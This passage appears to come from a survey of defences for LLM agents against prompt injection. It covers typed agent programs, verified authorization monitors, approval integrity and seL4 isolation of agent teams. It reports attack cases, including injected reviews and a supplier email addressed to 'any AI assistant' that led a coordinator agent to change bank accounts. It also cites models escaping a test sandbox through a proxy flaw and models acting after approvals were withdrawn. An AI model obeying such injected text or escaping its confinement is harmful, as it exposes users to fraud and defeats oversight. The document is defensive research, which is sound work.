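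Odersky and colleagues also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo. They ran 963 attacks against each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and AgentDojo counted one as successful. In that attack, the user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an injected review recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user. AgentDojo scored this as a success because it checks for the attacker's text in the answer. The type system had not failed, since the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, but the user still saw the attacker's recommendation and might act on it.

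TACIT completed more of the banking tasks than CaMeL when both used Gemini (56.9% compared with 52.8%), but fewer of the office tasks when both used o4-mini (52.9% compared with 81.4%).

Writing typed programs did not by itself make agents much less capable. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of software repairs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. At most 8% of the customer-service snippets needed another attempt.

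### Hidden constructors and effect types

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies a similar idea in Haskell. Its implementation is called ELBA (TypeGuard in an earlier version). The harness calls the function `agent` with a prompt and a list of definitions the model may use. The model's program must have the type that the surrounding code expects. ELBA prompts the model for a program, checks it against that type, and runs it if it passes.

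In Haskell, a function's type shows what effects it can have. A program of type `Int` computes a whole number and can do nothing else. If an attacker asks an AI calculator to delete all files before computing a factorial, the model may write a program that does so. That program's type would include `IO`, Haskell's mark for general input and output, so ELBA would reject it. A few Haskell functions hide effects from the type, but Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language, removes them.

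The main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. Every entry it writes must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The library gives the model three functions:

```
dblpSearch      : finds papers on a topic
dblpFetchBib    : returns a paper's entry, of type Trusted Bib
appendToBibFile : adds a Trusted Bib to the file
```

The library hides the constructor for `Trusted`, the operation that creates values of that type, so the model's program cannot turn its own text into a `Trusted Bib`. The program can get one only by fetching an entry from DBLP.

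An *effect type* stops the program from bypassing the library and writing to the file with Haskell's standard `writeFile`. The harness requires the program to have type `BibIO`, an effect that only the library's three functions can produce. `writeFile` has the effect `IO`, so a program that uses it fails the check. Within these limits, the program can sort, filter and combine entries in any way.

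Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA's agent with an ordinary one on 100 topics, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. The ordinary agent, which had a web search tool, gave wrong authors, years or identifiers in 19 of its 1,002 citations, while ELBA's agent made no such errors in 925.

The types guarantee where an entry came from, but not that it is the right entry. Untrusted text in the prompt could still determine which DBLP paper the program cites, and taint tracking has the same limitation.

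### Types for the harness as well

TACIT checks only the snippets that the model submits, not the harness, which is the program that calls the model, builds its prompts and handles its replies. The harness can be in any language. Zhou and colleagues argue that it must also be in the typed language, including its control flow and retry logic. Otherwise, unchecked code could break the rule even if the checked program is safe. Examples include the retry loop that leaked information around CaMeL and the payment agent's faulty daily reset.

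They support this claim with a theorem. Let e be a program of type t, and let traces(e) be the set of all sequences of visible tool calls it can make. A property P is one that the type system enforces if

⊢ e : t implies P(traces(e)) for every program e,

where ⊢ e : t means that e passes the type check. The theorem is that P still holds when programs may also call `agent`.

The proof replaces each call to `agent` with ordinary code that gets a program from the model, checks its type, and runs it if the check passes or returns nothing if it fails. The result is a well-typed program in the original language, so it already has property P. A generated program may call `agent` again, so the proof assumes a limit on the depth of such calls and works up from depth zero. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

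The theorem extends whatever the types already enforce, and ordinary types enforce little. If the payment agent's total is a plain number, `set_total(read_number(summary))` passes the type check in Haskell as it would in Python. The programmer has to choose types that rule out this call, for example by giving the total its own type with a hidden constructor.

### ELBA on AgentDojo

For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Zhou and colleagues used LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO lowers a computation's trust level when the computation reads untrusted data, as in Biba's low-water mark policy. If the program attempts a write that requires a higher level than its current one, LIO stops it with an error. The type check ensures that the model's program uses LIO's functions, but in this experiment LIO checked the flows at run time, not statically.

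Four recent models resisted all the ordinary attacks even with the policies off, so those attacks did not test the defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worse case. ELBA's agent reads data by passing it to a subagent, which is a further call to `agent` with its own instructions. Whenever the data contained an injection, the researchers deleted those instructions and left only the attacker's text, so that the subagent would carry it out. They ran 735 such attacks on each model.

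| Model | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.2% | 0% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.4% | 0% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 15.5% | 0% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 0% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

The zeros exclude 29 runs in which the agent opened a fixed web address, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues inspected these runs by hand and found no violation of the policy.

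This test is more informative than the ordinary attacks because it measures what happens after an injection has worked. The policies blocked every attack but also many legitimate actions. Without any attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with policies on, depending on the model, and 14 to 18 with them off. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its policies on. ELBA did better partly because its agent can read data and then write another program, whereas CaMeL fixes its program at the start. The extra model calls made ELBA about three times as slow.

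### LACUNA and the code around the gap

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a Scala program leave a gap that a model fills while the program runs. The harness marks the gap with `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the required result type. LACUNA compiles the model's code as if a programmer had typed it at that point, so the code can use every variable and function visible there.

LACUNA checks the types in a whole snippet before running any of it, so one type error stops the entire snippet. In one example, the model should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. Its code subtracts correctly but returns a sentence instead of the number. In a language like Python, the balance would change before the error was detected. LACUNA rejects the snippet before it runs, so the balance stays at 100.

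The same example shows a danger for authorization code. The snippet could change the balance because the variable was visible at the gap, so the position of a call to `agent` determines the model's permissions. If a programmer calls `agent` where `spent` is visible, the model can write `spent = 0`, and the compiler will accept it.

In LACUNA, capture checking and safe mode are optional. Without safe mode, a snippet can use reflection or start other programs, and Zhao and colleagues advise treating it as ordinary untrusted code. On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded across two models. Zhao and colleagues attribute such cases to attackers misusing permissions that the task needed.

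### The payment agent with typed programs

The payment agent can use these methods if its harness shows the model's program only two names:

```
# visible to the model's program
bills  : List[Bill]
submit : (Text, Int) ->{bank} Result

# hidden inside the harness
policy, spent, authorize, pay
```

`bank` is the capability to make payments, and `Result` is a plain value that reports whether the payment went through. The compiler would judge these lines as follows:

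```
submit("landlord", 200)         # accepted
submit("stranger", 200)         # accepted; authorize refuses it later
pay("stranger", 200)            # rejected: no such name
policy.limit = 10000            # rejected: no such name
submit.policy.limit = 10000     # rejected: submit has no such field
```

The program can call the payment function, but no code it contains that refers to the policy will type-check. `submit` holds a reference to the policy internally, but safe mode blocks the reflection and unchecked casts that could extract it.

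The model may still read an attacker's email and follow its instructions, for example by writing `submit("power company", 200)`, which compiles and passes `authorize`. Zhao and colleagues write of such influence, "We only bound what that influence can do." Odersky and colleagues take the same position on untrusted text that their agent reads.

A model's program that passes the check cannot change the policy if the trusted base works and no other route leads to the policy. A file tool that can reach the policy file would be such a route, as would permission to run `python`. The harness must also keep its own code from changing the policy on the model's instructions.

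Ensuring that the model can influence the total only through requests depends more heavily on the harness. The generated program can affect the total only by calling `submit`, but the harness also receives the rest of the model's text. Giving the total a type with a hidden constructor would stop the harness from copying a number from a summary into the total. The harness could still call `start_day` inside a branch that depends on the text, because the call would type-check. LIO would catch this at run time if the harness labelled the text untrusted and required trust for any change to the total. The harness still needs resource limits and must fail closed.

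Hiding the policy does not guarantee argument integrity, since `submit` accepts any text as the payee. The harness could instead require a `UserPayee`, with a hidden constructor that only the code reading the user's instruction can use. The model's program could then no longer supply "power company" as text. But if the user had named both the landlord and the power company, an email could still determine which of them the program pays.

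Wrapping the email in `Classified` would close that gap too. The program could examine the email only with a pure function, and a function that calls `submit` is not pure because it uses `bank`. Except through the excluded channels, no payment could then depend on the email, whether through a copied value or a branch. But the agent could pay the rent stated in an email only if trusted code unwrapped the amount, which would be an endorsement.

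TACIT's banking interface for AgentDojo appears to omit this protection to keep such tasks possible. It wraps the contents of files, but the type of its `sendMoney` function includes no capability, and the instructions to the model mention side effects inside `map`. A program could therefore read a payee from a stranger's invoice and send the money inside `map`, and the compiler would treat the function as pure.

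## Verified authorization monitors and the code around them, 2026

A developer can also leave the agent unverified and prove properties only of the code that decides whether each call may run. Anderson's panel had this in mind when it asked for a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely. The proofs treat every request as arbitrary input, so they hold whatever the model writes. They don't cover the ordinary code that passes requests to the monitor and carries out its decisions.

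### Cedar's model and its Rust code

Cedar, Amazon's language for authorization policies, is an earlier case from ordinary software. Its engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of this engine, a short model in Lean that serves as the specification and the Rust code that applications run.

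The team proved in Lean that a matching forbid policy overrides every permit, that the engine refuses any request no policy permits, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. No proof connects the Lean model to the Rust code, so the team runs both every day on millions of random inputs and compares the answers. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and random testing found 21 more.

The engine skips a policy that causes an error, for example by reading a field that does not exist. If that policy was meant to forbid something, its prohibition is not enforced. A separate validator catches such mistakes in advance, and the team proved that a policy accepted by the formal model's validator never causes a type error. *Cedar* (2024) adds a verified translation of policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. An administrator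 can use it to check whether an edited policy allows any request that the old one refused.

Cedar's engine does not keep a running total, so the payment agent's harness would have to supply the day's spending with each request. Cedar's proofs do not cover where that number comes from.

### One call through Agenra

Agenra, the policy language from the opening section, does keep such state, and its compiled Lean code makes the decisions in the running system. In its main example, an agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report, once. Before the agent starts, the application installs three rules: the message body must come from a tool called `Sanitize`, which selects the public fields; the recipient must be the address that a designated directory lookup returns; and the agent gets only one attempt.

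A call then takes this path:

1. The agent proposes `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`, where `s` and `a` are handles for stored results.
2. Python converts the handles into Lean's identifiers and forwards the call to a separate Lean process, which holds the security state.
3. Lean retrieves the stored values and checks their labels, the body's origin, the recipient and the remaining quota. The call needs quota on two lists, one for the user's permissions and one for the application's own limits.
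4. If every check passes, Lean deducts the call from both quotas. Only then does Python run the mail tool.
5. Python reports the result to Lean, which stores it with its label and a record of the values it came from. The agent receives a new handle.

Stored values never change, so the agent cannot submit the private report while claiming to use the public summary. Two results with identical text have different handles, so a copy of the summary from another source does not count as output from `Sanitize`.

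Agenra does not refund the quota if the tool fails, because a message that seems to have failed may still have reached Alice, and a refund would let the agent send it again. The drawback is that a harmless network error can use up the only attempt. Agenra also handles one call at a time, so two payments of 200 cannot both pass against a total limit of 300.

The application can also require a person's approval for `Send`. Each approval, called a permit, covers one operation with exact arguments and handles, and Lean marks it as used before the tool runs. If the agent produces the same summary again, it needs a new permit. A permit does not override the other rules, so the agent cannot send the raw report even if a person approves it.

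### How a wider permission can block a task

Quotas make policies harder to edit safely. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy lists the permission to delete B first and the permission to delete A second. For each call, Agenra uses the first matching permission that has quota left. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either object, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B.

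| Calls | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Allows both | Allows both |
| Delete A, then B | Allows both | A uses the first permission, and the second does not cover B, so Agenra refuses to delete B |
| Delete A, then A again | Refuses the second call | Allows both, using one permission for each |

The change only added a permission, but it blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. A developer who tested only "B, then A" would miss both problems.

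A better rule for choosing which permission to use would not always help. Suppose one permission covers a single deletion of A or B, and another covers a single deletion of A or C. When the agent deletes A, the monitor must use up one of them before the next request arrives. If it uses the first, it must refuse a later request to delete B, and if it uses the second, it must refuse a later request to delete C.

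Agenra can check whether a policy edit preserves every sequence of calls that worked before. It looks for a relation between the old and new quota counters. The relation must hold at the start, and whenever the old policy can charge a call, the new policy must be able to charge it too, with the relation still holding afterwards. If Agenra finds such a relation, old sequences of any length will still work.

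The team wrote 51 revisions to test Agenra. Agenra certified the 21 that preserved all existing workflows and none of the other 30. It also certified a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a free quota from five messages to ten. Agenra can fail to certify a harmless edit, so these results do not show how often it would succeed on other policies.

A certified edit can still be unsafe. For example, raising the report's send quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but lets the agent send the report twice. To find such problems, Agenra can search all sequences up to a chosen length in a model of the tools. For the report task, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds and searching those of up to eight took 154 seconds, so exhaustive search is practical only for short tasks.

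### Quotas and request-only influence

A quota is meant to make each decision depend on earlier requests. Request-only influence permits this because it compares runs in which the model submits the same requests. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proved that, for given rules, state, request and tool outcome, Agenra's base monitor has only one possible decision and next state. The step-by-step argument for the pure `authorize` function therefore applies here if the runs also have the same tool outcomes.

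Tool outcomes, like clock readings, can change a decision. For example, the address a directory lookup returns determines where the agent may send the report. If two lookups return different addresses, Agenra disables the permission to send for the rest of the task.

In Agenra, a refused call leaves the security state unchanged. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), whose monitor has no correctness proof, every refusal instead multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. The score starts at 0.8, so three refusals in a row reduce it to about 0.27, below the threshold of 0.3 at which the agent loses all its permissions. These refusals still result from requests, but an injected email that provokes three bad requests could stop the payment agent from paying the rent.

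### Where Agenra's proof stops

Agenra's counters are in the Lean process, but the trusted Python code controls Lean's input and what happens after Lean returns a result. Agenra does not isolate that code from other Python code in the same process, so a model-written program running there could change the arguments after Lean approves them, or call the mail tool directly.

An integration mistake can defeat the monitor even without an attacker. Some agent frameworks call the monitor through a callback, and the monitor refuses a tool call by raising an error. If the framework only logs the error, the tool runs anyway.

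The policy can also be incomplete. An early version for the report task did not require the message body to come from `Sanitize`. When the team replayed calls captured from agents under attack, the verified core allowed five that sent Alice text from other sources, while a simple hand-written guard refused them. Lean applied the policy correctly both before and after the team added the missing rule.

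In one set of trials, an unguarded Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacks. Neither Agenra nor the hand-written guard let the report through in any of the 20. The trials therefore show that an outside check helps, but not that Agenra's proofs made it better than the hand-written guard.

### Proving that actions pass through a check

Agenra assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) proves a version of this property for a system made by McCann's company, Mashin. Programs in the formal model can only issue instructions, such as "make a web request", and a wrapper runs four checks before carrying out each one.

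McCann's theorem, machine-checked in Rocq, states that every program run through the wrapper satisfies a predicate called `gov_safe`. The predicate tracks a flag that starts as false and becomes true when a check runs, and it fails if any action occurs while the flag is false.

The predicate `gov_safe` is fairly weak by itself. A check sets the flag to true whatever its result, and the flag never returns to false. A program that made one check, ignored a refusal and then performed a hundred actions would satisfy the predicate. The wrapper's definition provides stronger protection by putting checks before every instruction and entering an endless loop after a refusal. McCann separately proved that a refused instruction performs no action.

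These results assume that the real system matches the model and has no other way to act. McCann compared the two on more than 70,000 random inputs. The tests found a bug on the 188th input, and the two never disagreed after it was fixed. This is good evidence that the permission logic matches the model, but it is not a proof about the whole system.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, make a similar assumption for agents that test websites for security flaws. Their Lean proof holds for any model, as long as the monitor sees every action and records it accurately. Meeting that condition can be difficult. For example, if a contract allows the agent to read pages but not submit forms, a monitor in the operating system can see the connection but not the type of request, because the request is encrypted. The monitor has to examine the request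 before encryption.

### Approvals that no longer apply

A monitor can also rely on an approval that is genuine but does not cover the action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories from three agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that were hidden on the screen. In the other 5, something changed after the approval. For example, after a user approved `sh ./script.sh`, the product OpenClaw would run the script even if someone had since rewritten it.

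A monitor can recheck each fact just before acting and still allow an unauthorized action if the facts belong to different approvals. Suppose the user approves version 7 of the plumber's invoice. The plumber then issues version 8, which the user approves but later rejects. The approval for version 7 is still active. A monitor that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval of the current version will find the first in the version 7 approval and the second in the withdrawn version 8 approval, although the user has no active approval for version 8.

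Let J be an approval together with its supporting facts, and let i be a required condition. The faulty monitor checks

∀i ∃J: J satisfies i

whereas Santos-Grueiro requires

∃J ∀i: J satisfies i

so that a single approval meets every condition. The protected service makes this check and performs the action in one indivisible step. Lean proofs guarantee that every action had a complete, current approval when it took place. They assume that no action bypasses the service, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that the services issuing approvals are honest. They do not cover the Python code that implements the design.

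If the approval service and the bank are separate systems, they may be unable to check the approval and make the payment in one indivisible step. In that case, the approval service can issue an expiring, single-use reservation, which the bank consumes when it makes the payment. If the user then withdraws the approval, the payment can still go through until the reservation expires.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would respect a withdrawn approval without enforcement. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions remained valid. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without authorization when one of these changed without notice, and 1 of 36 when the model received a notice. The protected service allowed no unauthorized changes in either case, because it did not depend on the model detecting the change.

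### Approved values in memory

Much more time can pass between approval and action when an agent remembers information between conversations. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep untrusted memories behind handles until someone confirms the exact value on a screen they call the gate. They prove two properties and check the single-user core of both in Lean.

*Action Integrity* guarantees that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value the user confirmed for that tool. This is argument integrity, with the confirmation as the endorsement. *Reasoning Integrity* concerns the agent's behaviour as a whole. Let D(ρ) be everything the gate displays in a run ρ, including the decisions made there, and let B(ρ) be the agent's operations, tool calls and replies. For two runs with the same starting state, user input and random choices,

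D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) implies B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

even if their untrusted memories differ. Those memories can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. Both properties assume that the system labels sources correctly, never alters stored values and displays them accurately.

A confirmation in PerMIT covers more than a permit in Agenra because it is tied to one value and one tool, but not to a task, time or argument. If the user confirms 450 as a reference number for `pay`, the agent could later use 450 as the amount without asking again.

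The gate can also be a language model. No attack succeeded in tests with model verifiers, but with such a gate, Action Integrity guarantees only that a model accepted the value, not that the user did.

### Models that take part in the decision

Some systems deliberately let a model make part of the authorization decision. How this affects isolation depends on when the model acts and what it has read.

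| System | When the model acts | What it has read | What checks its output | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Before the task and after tool results | The user's task, then the tool results | A solver detects new permissions, and an approver accepts or refuses them | Policy integrity |
| ActGov, writing policies | Before deployment | Tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and earlier attacks | A solver and administrators | None once the policy is fixed |
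| ActGov, running | Before a tool call | The call and relevant context, which may include untrusted text | Code limits the answer to a fixed list | Request-only influence and argument integrity |
| FlowSeal | When protected data might leave | Protected records and the proposed message | Nothing beyond the required one-word answer | Request-only influence |
| PerMIT with a model at the gate | Before the release of an untrusted value | The value, its source and the user's instruction | Nothing before release | Policy integrity and argument integrity |

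In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a model writes a policy for each task. If the user says "pay the bill in my inbox", the first policy might allow the agent only to read the email. After the agent reads it, the model might propose allowing a payment to the power company. An SMT solver finds that the new policy allows a call the old one did not, so Progent requires approval. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically.

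If the approver refuses every new permission, an injected email can at most make the policy stricter, but the agent also cannot pay the bill. If a person decides, the solver shows that the permission is new but not whether the email is genuine. If Progent is set to approve every change automatically, the email can add its own permission. The comparison does not detect a first policy that is already too broad. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The adaptive attack described earlier targeted these updates.

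*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves policy writing to before deployment. The SMT solver Z3 searches for any combination of facts in which a draft policy would break a security rule, and administrators review the result. The policy then stays fixed, so an email cannot change it. However, the policy relies on facts about each call, and a model supplies some of them, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If an injected email causes that model to wrongly report that the user chose the power company, the verified policy will rely on false information.

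On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of four models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. The policies transferred poorly to new settings. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 60% of AgentDyn's tasks under policies developed for that benchmark, but only 10% under policies developed for AgentDojo.

FlowSeal, presented in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), concerns confidentiality, but it also decides whether an action may run. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message and uses labels to track which protected records the agent has read. If the labels would block a message, a separate model compares it with those records and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. A simple text search would miss some leaks. For example, an attacker can mix true and false medical details in a shared document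 and ask the agent to delete the false ones, which reveals that the remaining details are true.

The confidentiality theorem does not cover cases where the model wrongly answers SAFE, so it does not limit how often leaks occur. In tests, 0% to 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The message under review can contain an attacker's text, but Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection outside their threat model.

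A model can also propose a value without being able to approve it. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), trusted code must validate a value from untrusted text before releasing it to one named field. For example, a model may read an error log and propose the path of a broken file. If the path is valid, the code can release it to the `file_path` field, but the log can never fill the field that records an approval. In 400 coding trials, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorized action got through.

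In the payment agent, a validator could check a proposed payee against the list and release the name only to the `payee` field, so the model could not add a stranger or approve its own request. The check would not stop an email from replacing the landlord with the power company, since both are on the list.

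## Separating agents and tools with the seL4 kernel, 2009 to 2026

Language-level isolation depends on the software beneath it. Joe-E's rules protect the payment agent's list of payees only if the Java runtime stops one object from overwriting another. The runtime in turn depends on the operating system's kernel, which runs in the processor's most privileged mode and can write to any memory. A kernel bug could change the list even if every line of the harness had passed a type checker. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) therefore argue in *seL4* that a system can be only as secure as its kernel.

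The software that confines agents has the same weakness. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. The environment's only outside connection was a proxy for downloading software packages, and the proxy had a flaw.

Writing the kernel in a safe language would not remove the problem. Klein and colleagues prototyped the kernel in Haskell but did not write the final version in it, partly because Haskell's runtime was much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify. Their kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. As a microkernel, it manages only basics such as memory, threads, messages and access control, while device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Programs act through capabilities, which the kernel stores where no program can write.

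### Three proofs about one kernel

In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that the C code matches a specification of how the kernel should behave. Let C(s, e) be the set of states the code can reach from state s through a sequence of events e, and let A(s, e) be the set the specification allows. The theorem is

C(s, e) ⊆ A(s, e) for all s and e.

The proof implies that the seL4 kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop, and that no malformed call can subvert it. It assumes nothing about what user programs do, so it also covers any program a model might write. The proof took about 20 person-years, and its final stage alone uncovered 144 defects in the C code. It does not show that the specification matches what users want.

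Two years later, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved that the kernel enforces limits on who can change what. A designer divides the system into components and draws a policy p, a graph of which component may write to, read from or send messages to which. Suppose component a makes a kernel call that takes the system from state s to state s′. If the capabilities in s give no more authority than p allows, then:

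- *Integrity:* every difference between s and s′ is a change that p allows a to make.
- *Authority confinement:* the capabilities in s′ still give no more authority than p allows.

Authority confinement restores the starting condition for the next call, so both properties hold over any number of calls. The theorems do not apply while a component with full control over another is running, so someone has to verify the controlling component's code separately.

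The original theorems also had a gap that matters for a payment monitor. The kernel's procedure call gave the caller so much power over the program it called that the proof had to treat the two as one component. Version 11.0.0 of seL4 introduced a narrower permission for such calls (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 11.0.0 Release*, 2019). *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* (Brecknell, 2022) describes a later version of the theorems, in which the caller and the called program can be separate components if neither can send the other capabilities.

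*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves confidentiality by comparing two runs, as noninterference does. The proof guarantees that a component can learn only what the policy permits. It requires a fixed schedule for switching between components, no device interrupts except the timer's, and no devices that write directly to memory. A procedure call counts as a flow in both directions because the caller receives an answer.

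The proof does not cover timing channels, such as those that arise when components share a processor's cache. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes continuing work to formalize defences against them. This gap matters less for authorization than for keeping secrets, because the time a check takes might reveal the day's total but could not change it.

### Which versions have the proofs

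Each proof covers particular processors and kernel settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News*. "Time budgets" refers to MCS, a version of the kernel that treats processor time as a capability.

| Configuration | Code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX 6 Sabre Lite board) | Proved, including the compiled program | Proved |
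| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved, with confidentiality completed in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit x86 | Proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V with time budgets | Proved | Not proved |
| 64-bit Arm with time budgets | In progress | Not proved |

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Defects have appeared in code that the proofs assume is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a flaw that let some programs crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm. The flaw affected even verified configurations, because the proofs assume that operations on the processor's cache work correctly. The next release fixed more flaws outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported.

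### One protection domain per agent and tool

Alhindi's system uses seL4 to run teams of agents. Each agent and tool has its own *protection domain*, a program with separate memory and capabilities. The main example is a small firm's accounts team, in which five agents check and pay suppliers' invoices.

An agent calls a tool over a *channel*, and the kernel refuses any call on a channel the agent does not hold. Each of a tool's functions can have its own channel. The bank tool has four channels. The approval agent can use only the one for approving payments, and the payment agent can make payments but not approve them, so both must act before money moves.

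The kernel also identifies the caller. Each channel has a *badge*, a number that the kernel delivers with every call and the caller cannot alter. The bank therefore records the real approver, even if a hijacked agent puts a different name in its message.

Agents can take minutes to finish a task, so they hand work to each other through shared memory instead of calls. Each pair of agents that may work together has two memory regions, one for tasks and one for replies, and each agent can write to only one of them. If an agent tries to write anywhere else outside its own memory, the kernel reports the fault to a supervisor program, which leaves the agent stopped.

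The designer lists the tools and links for each agent in a short policy file. A generator and seL4's build tool turn this file into a bootable system and a report of every capability each domain will hold. These permissions cannot change after the system starts. For the accounts team, the report covers 22 domains and runs to 60,207 lines, so in practice a program has to analyse it.

### The payment monitor in its own domain

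The payment agent could use four domains:

```
agent:     may call submit, and contact the model
monitor:   holds policy, spent and authorize; may call pay
settings:  may call set_payees and set_limit
bank:      holds the bank password; provides pay
```

The `agent` domain contains the loop that calls the model, as well as any programs the model writes. The table shows what happens if an attacker gains complete control of that domain.

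| The attacker's code tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Write to `spent` or `PAYEES` | The kernel stops the agent, because that memory belongs to another domain |
| Call `pay` directly | The kernel refuses, because the agent has no channel to it |
| Change the limit by posing as `settings` | The kernel refuses, because the agent has no channel to `set_limit` |
| Change a request after the check | The monitor is unaffected, because it has its own copy of the message |
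| Submit 250 for the landlord | `authorize` refuses, because 300 + 250 exceeds 500 |
| Submit 200 for the power company | `authorize` allows it |

This arrangement removes most of the harness from the trusted base. In the designs described in earlier sections, a mistaken line such as `spent = 0` in the harness could defeat the check, but here the same line in the agent's loop would change only the agent's own variable. Python's `__closure__` attribute is also harmless, because `pay` is not in the agent's memory.

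The designer can still reintroduce those flaws through the channels. If the agent could call `set_total`, its loop could copy a false total from the model's summary and send it to the monitor, and the kernel would deliver the message. A reviewer therefore has to examine every function that the agent can call and the monitor code that handles each call.

If `submit` is the only such function and the monitor's code is correct, the agent cannot change the policy, so policy integrity holds. Request-only influence also holds, apart from effects such as delays, because the monitor receives nothing from the model except requests. The seL4 proofs do not establish that `authorize` is correct. In Alhindi's system, the tools are small C programs. They belong to the trusted base, along with the kernel, the generator, the supervisor, the device drivers and the *relay*, a program that passes messages between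 the agents and the model.

The payment to the power company succeeds because the kernel does not check the contents of a permitted call. Argument integrity requires additional rules about where the payee came from, such as those in CaMeL and FIDES.

### A team that fails although each agent passes

Permissions that look safe for each agent can be dangerous in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted input (U), reach private data or sensitive systems (P), and change something or communicate with the outside world (C). An agent that can do all three could follow an attacker's instruction to leak or misuse private data.

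Alhindi applied this rule to each member of the accounts team and then to the whole team.

| Agent | What it can use | Properties | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier emails | U | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice | Firm's records, shared ledger | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Coordinator | Bank status, list of payees, ledger, control of other agents | P, C | Passes | Fails |
| Approval | Firm's records, payment approvals, ledger | P, C | Passes | Fails |
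| Payment | Bank status, payments, ledger | P, C | Passes | Fails |

No single agent has all three properties, but text moves between the agents. The email agent passes the invoices to the invoice agent, which reports to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, where the approval and payment agents can read them. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore reach every agent that can act.

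The check represents these routes as a graph. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to memory the second reads, or to a tool the second reads from. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach by following the arrows, R(P) those that private data can reach, and K those that can change something. The team fails if

R(U) ∩ R(P) ∩ K ≠ ∅.

In the accounts team, R(U) and R(P) each contain all five agents, so the intersection contains every agent except the email agent, which cannot change anything.

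The graph includes every channel and memory link between agents, because it comes from the same specification that the kernel enforces. However, the designer assigns the labels U, P and C. If the designer forgot to mark the mailbox as untrusted, the team would pass the check.

### Replacing the email agent with a parser

Alhindi tested the predicted route with an email that appeared to come from a supplier's usual address. It contained a genuine invoice and a new bank account number. In a note addressed to "any AI assistant", the sender claimed that the firm's owner had confirmed the new account by phone, and asked the assistant to update the bank's records before the invoice was approved.

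The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the supplier's account in 7 of them. In one run, it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment to those suppliers would have used the new account.

In the repaired team, a parser replaces the email agent. The parser is a small program with no model that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The design explains this result better than the number of runs does, because no model could read the note.

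The team check accepts the repair because it has a rule to ignore untrusted text that passes through the parser. The parser endorses those four fields, in the sense used in the section on endorsement. A supplier can still enter a false total, so the invoice agent has to check the total against the firm's orders and receipts. The parser also discards genuine notices that a supplier has changed banks, so the firm needs another way to handle them.

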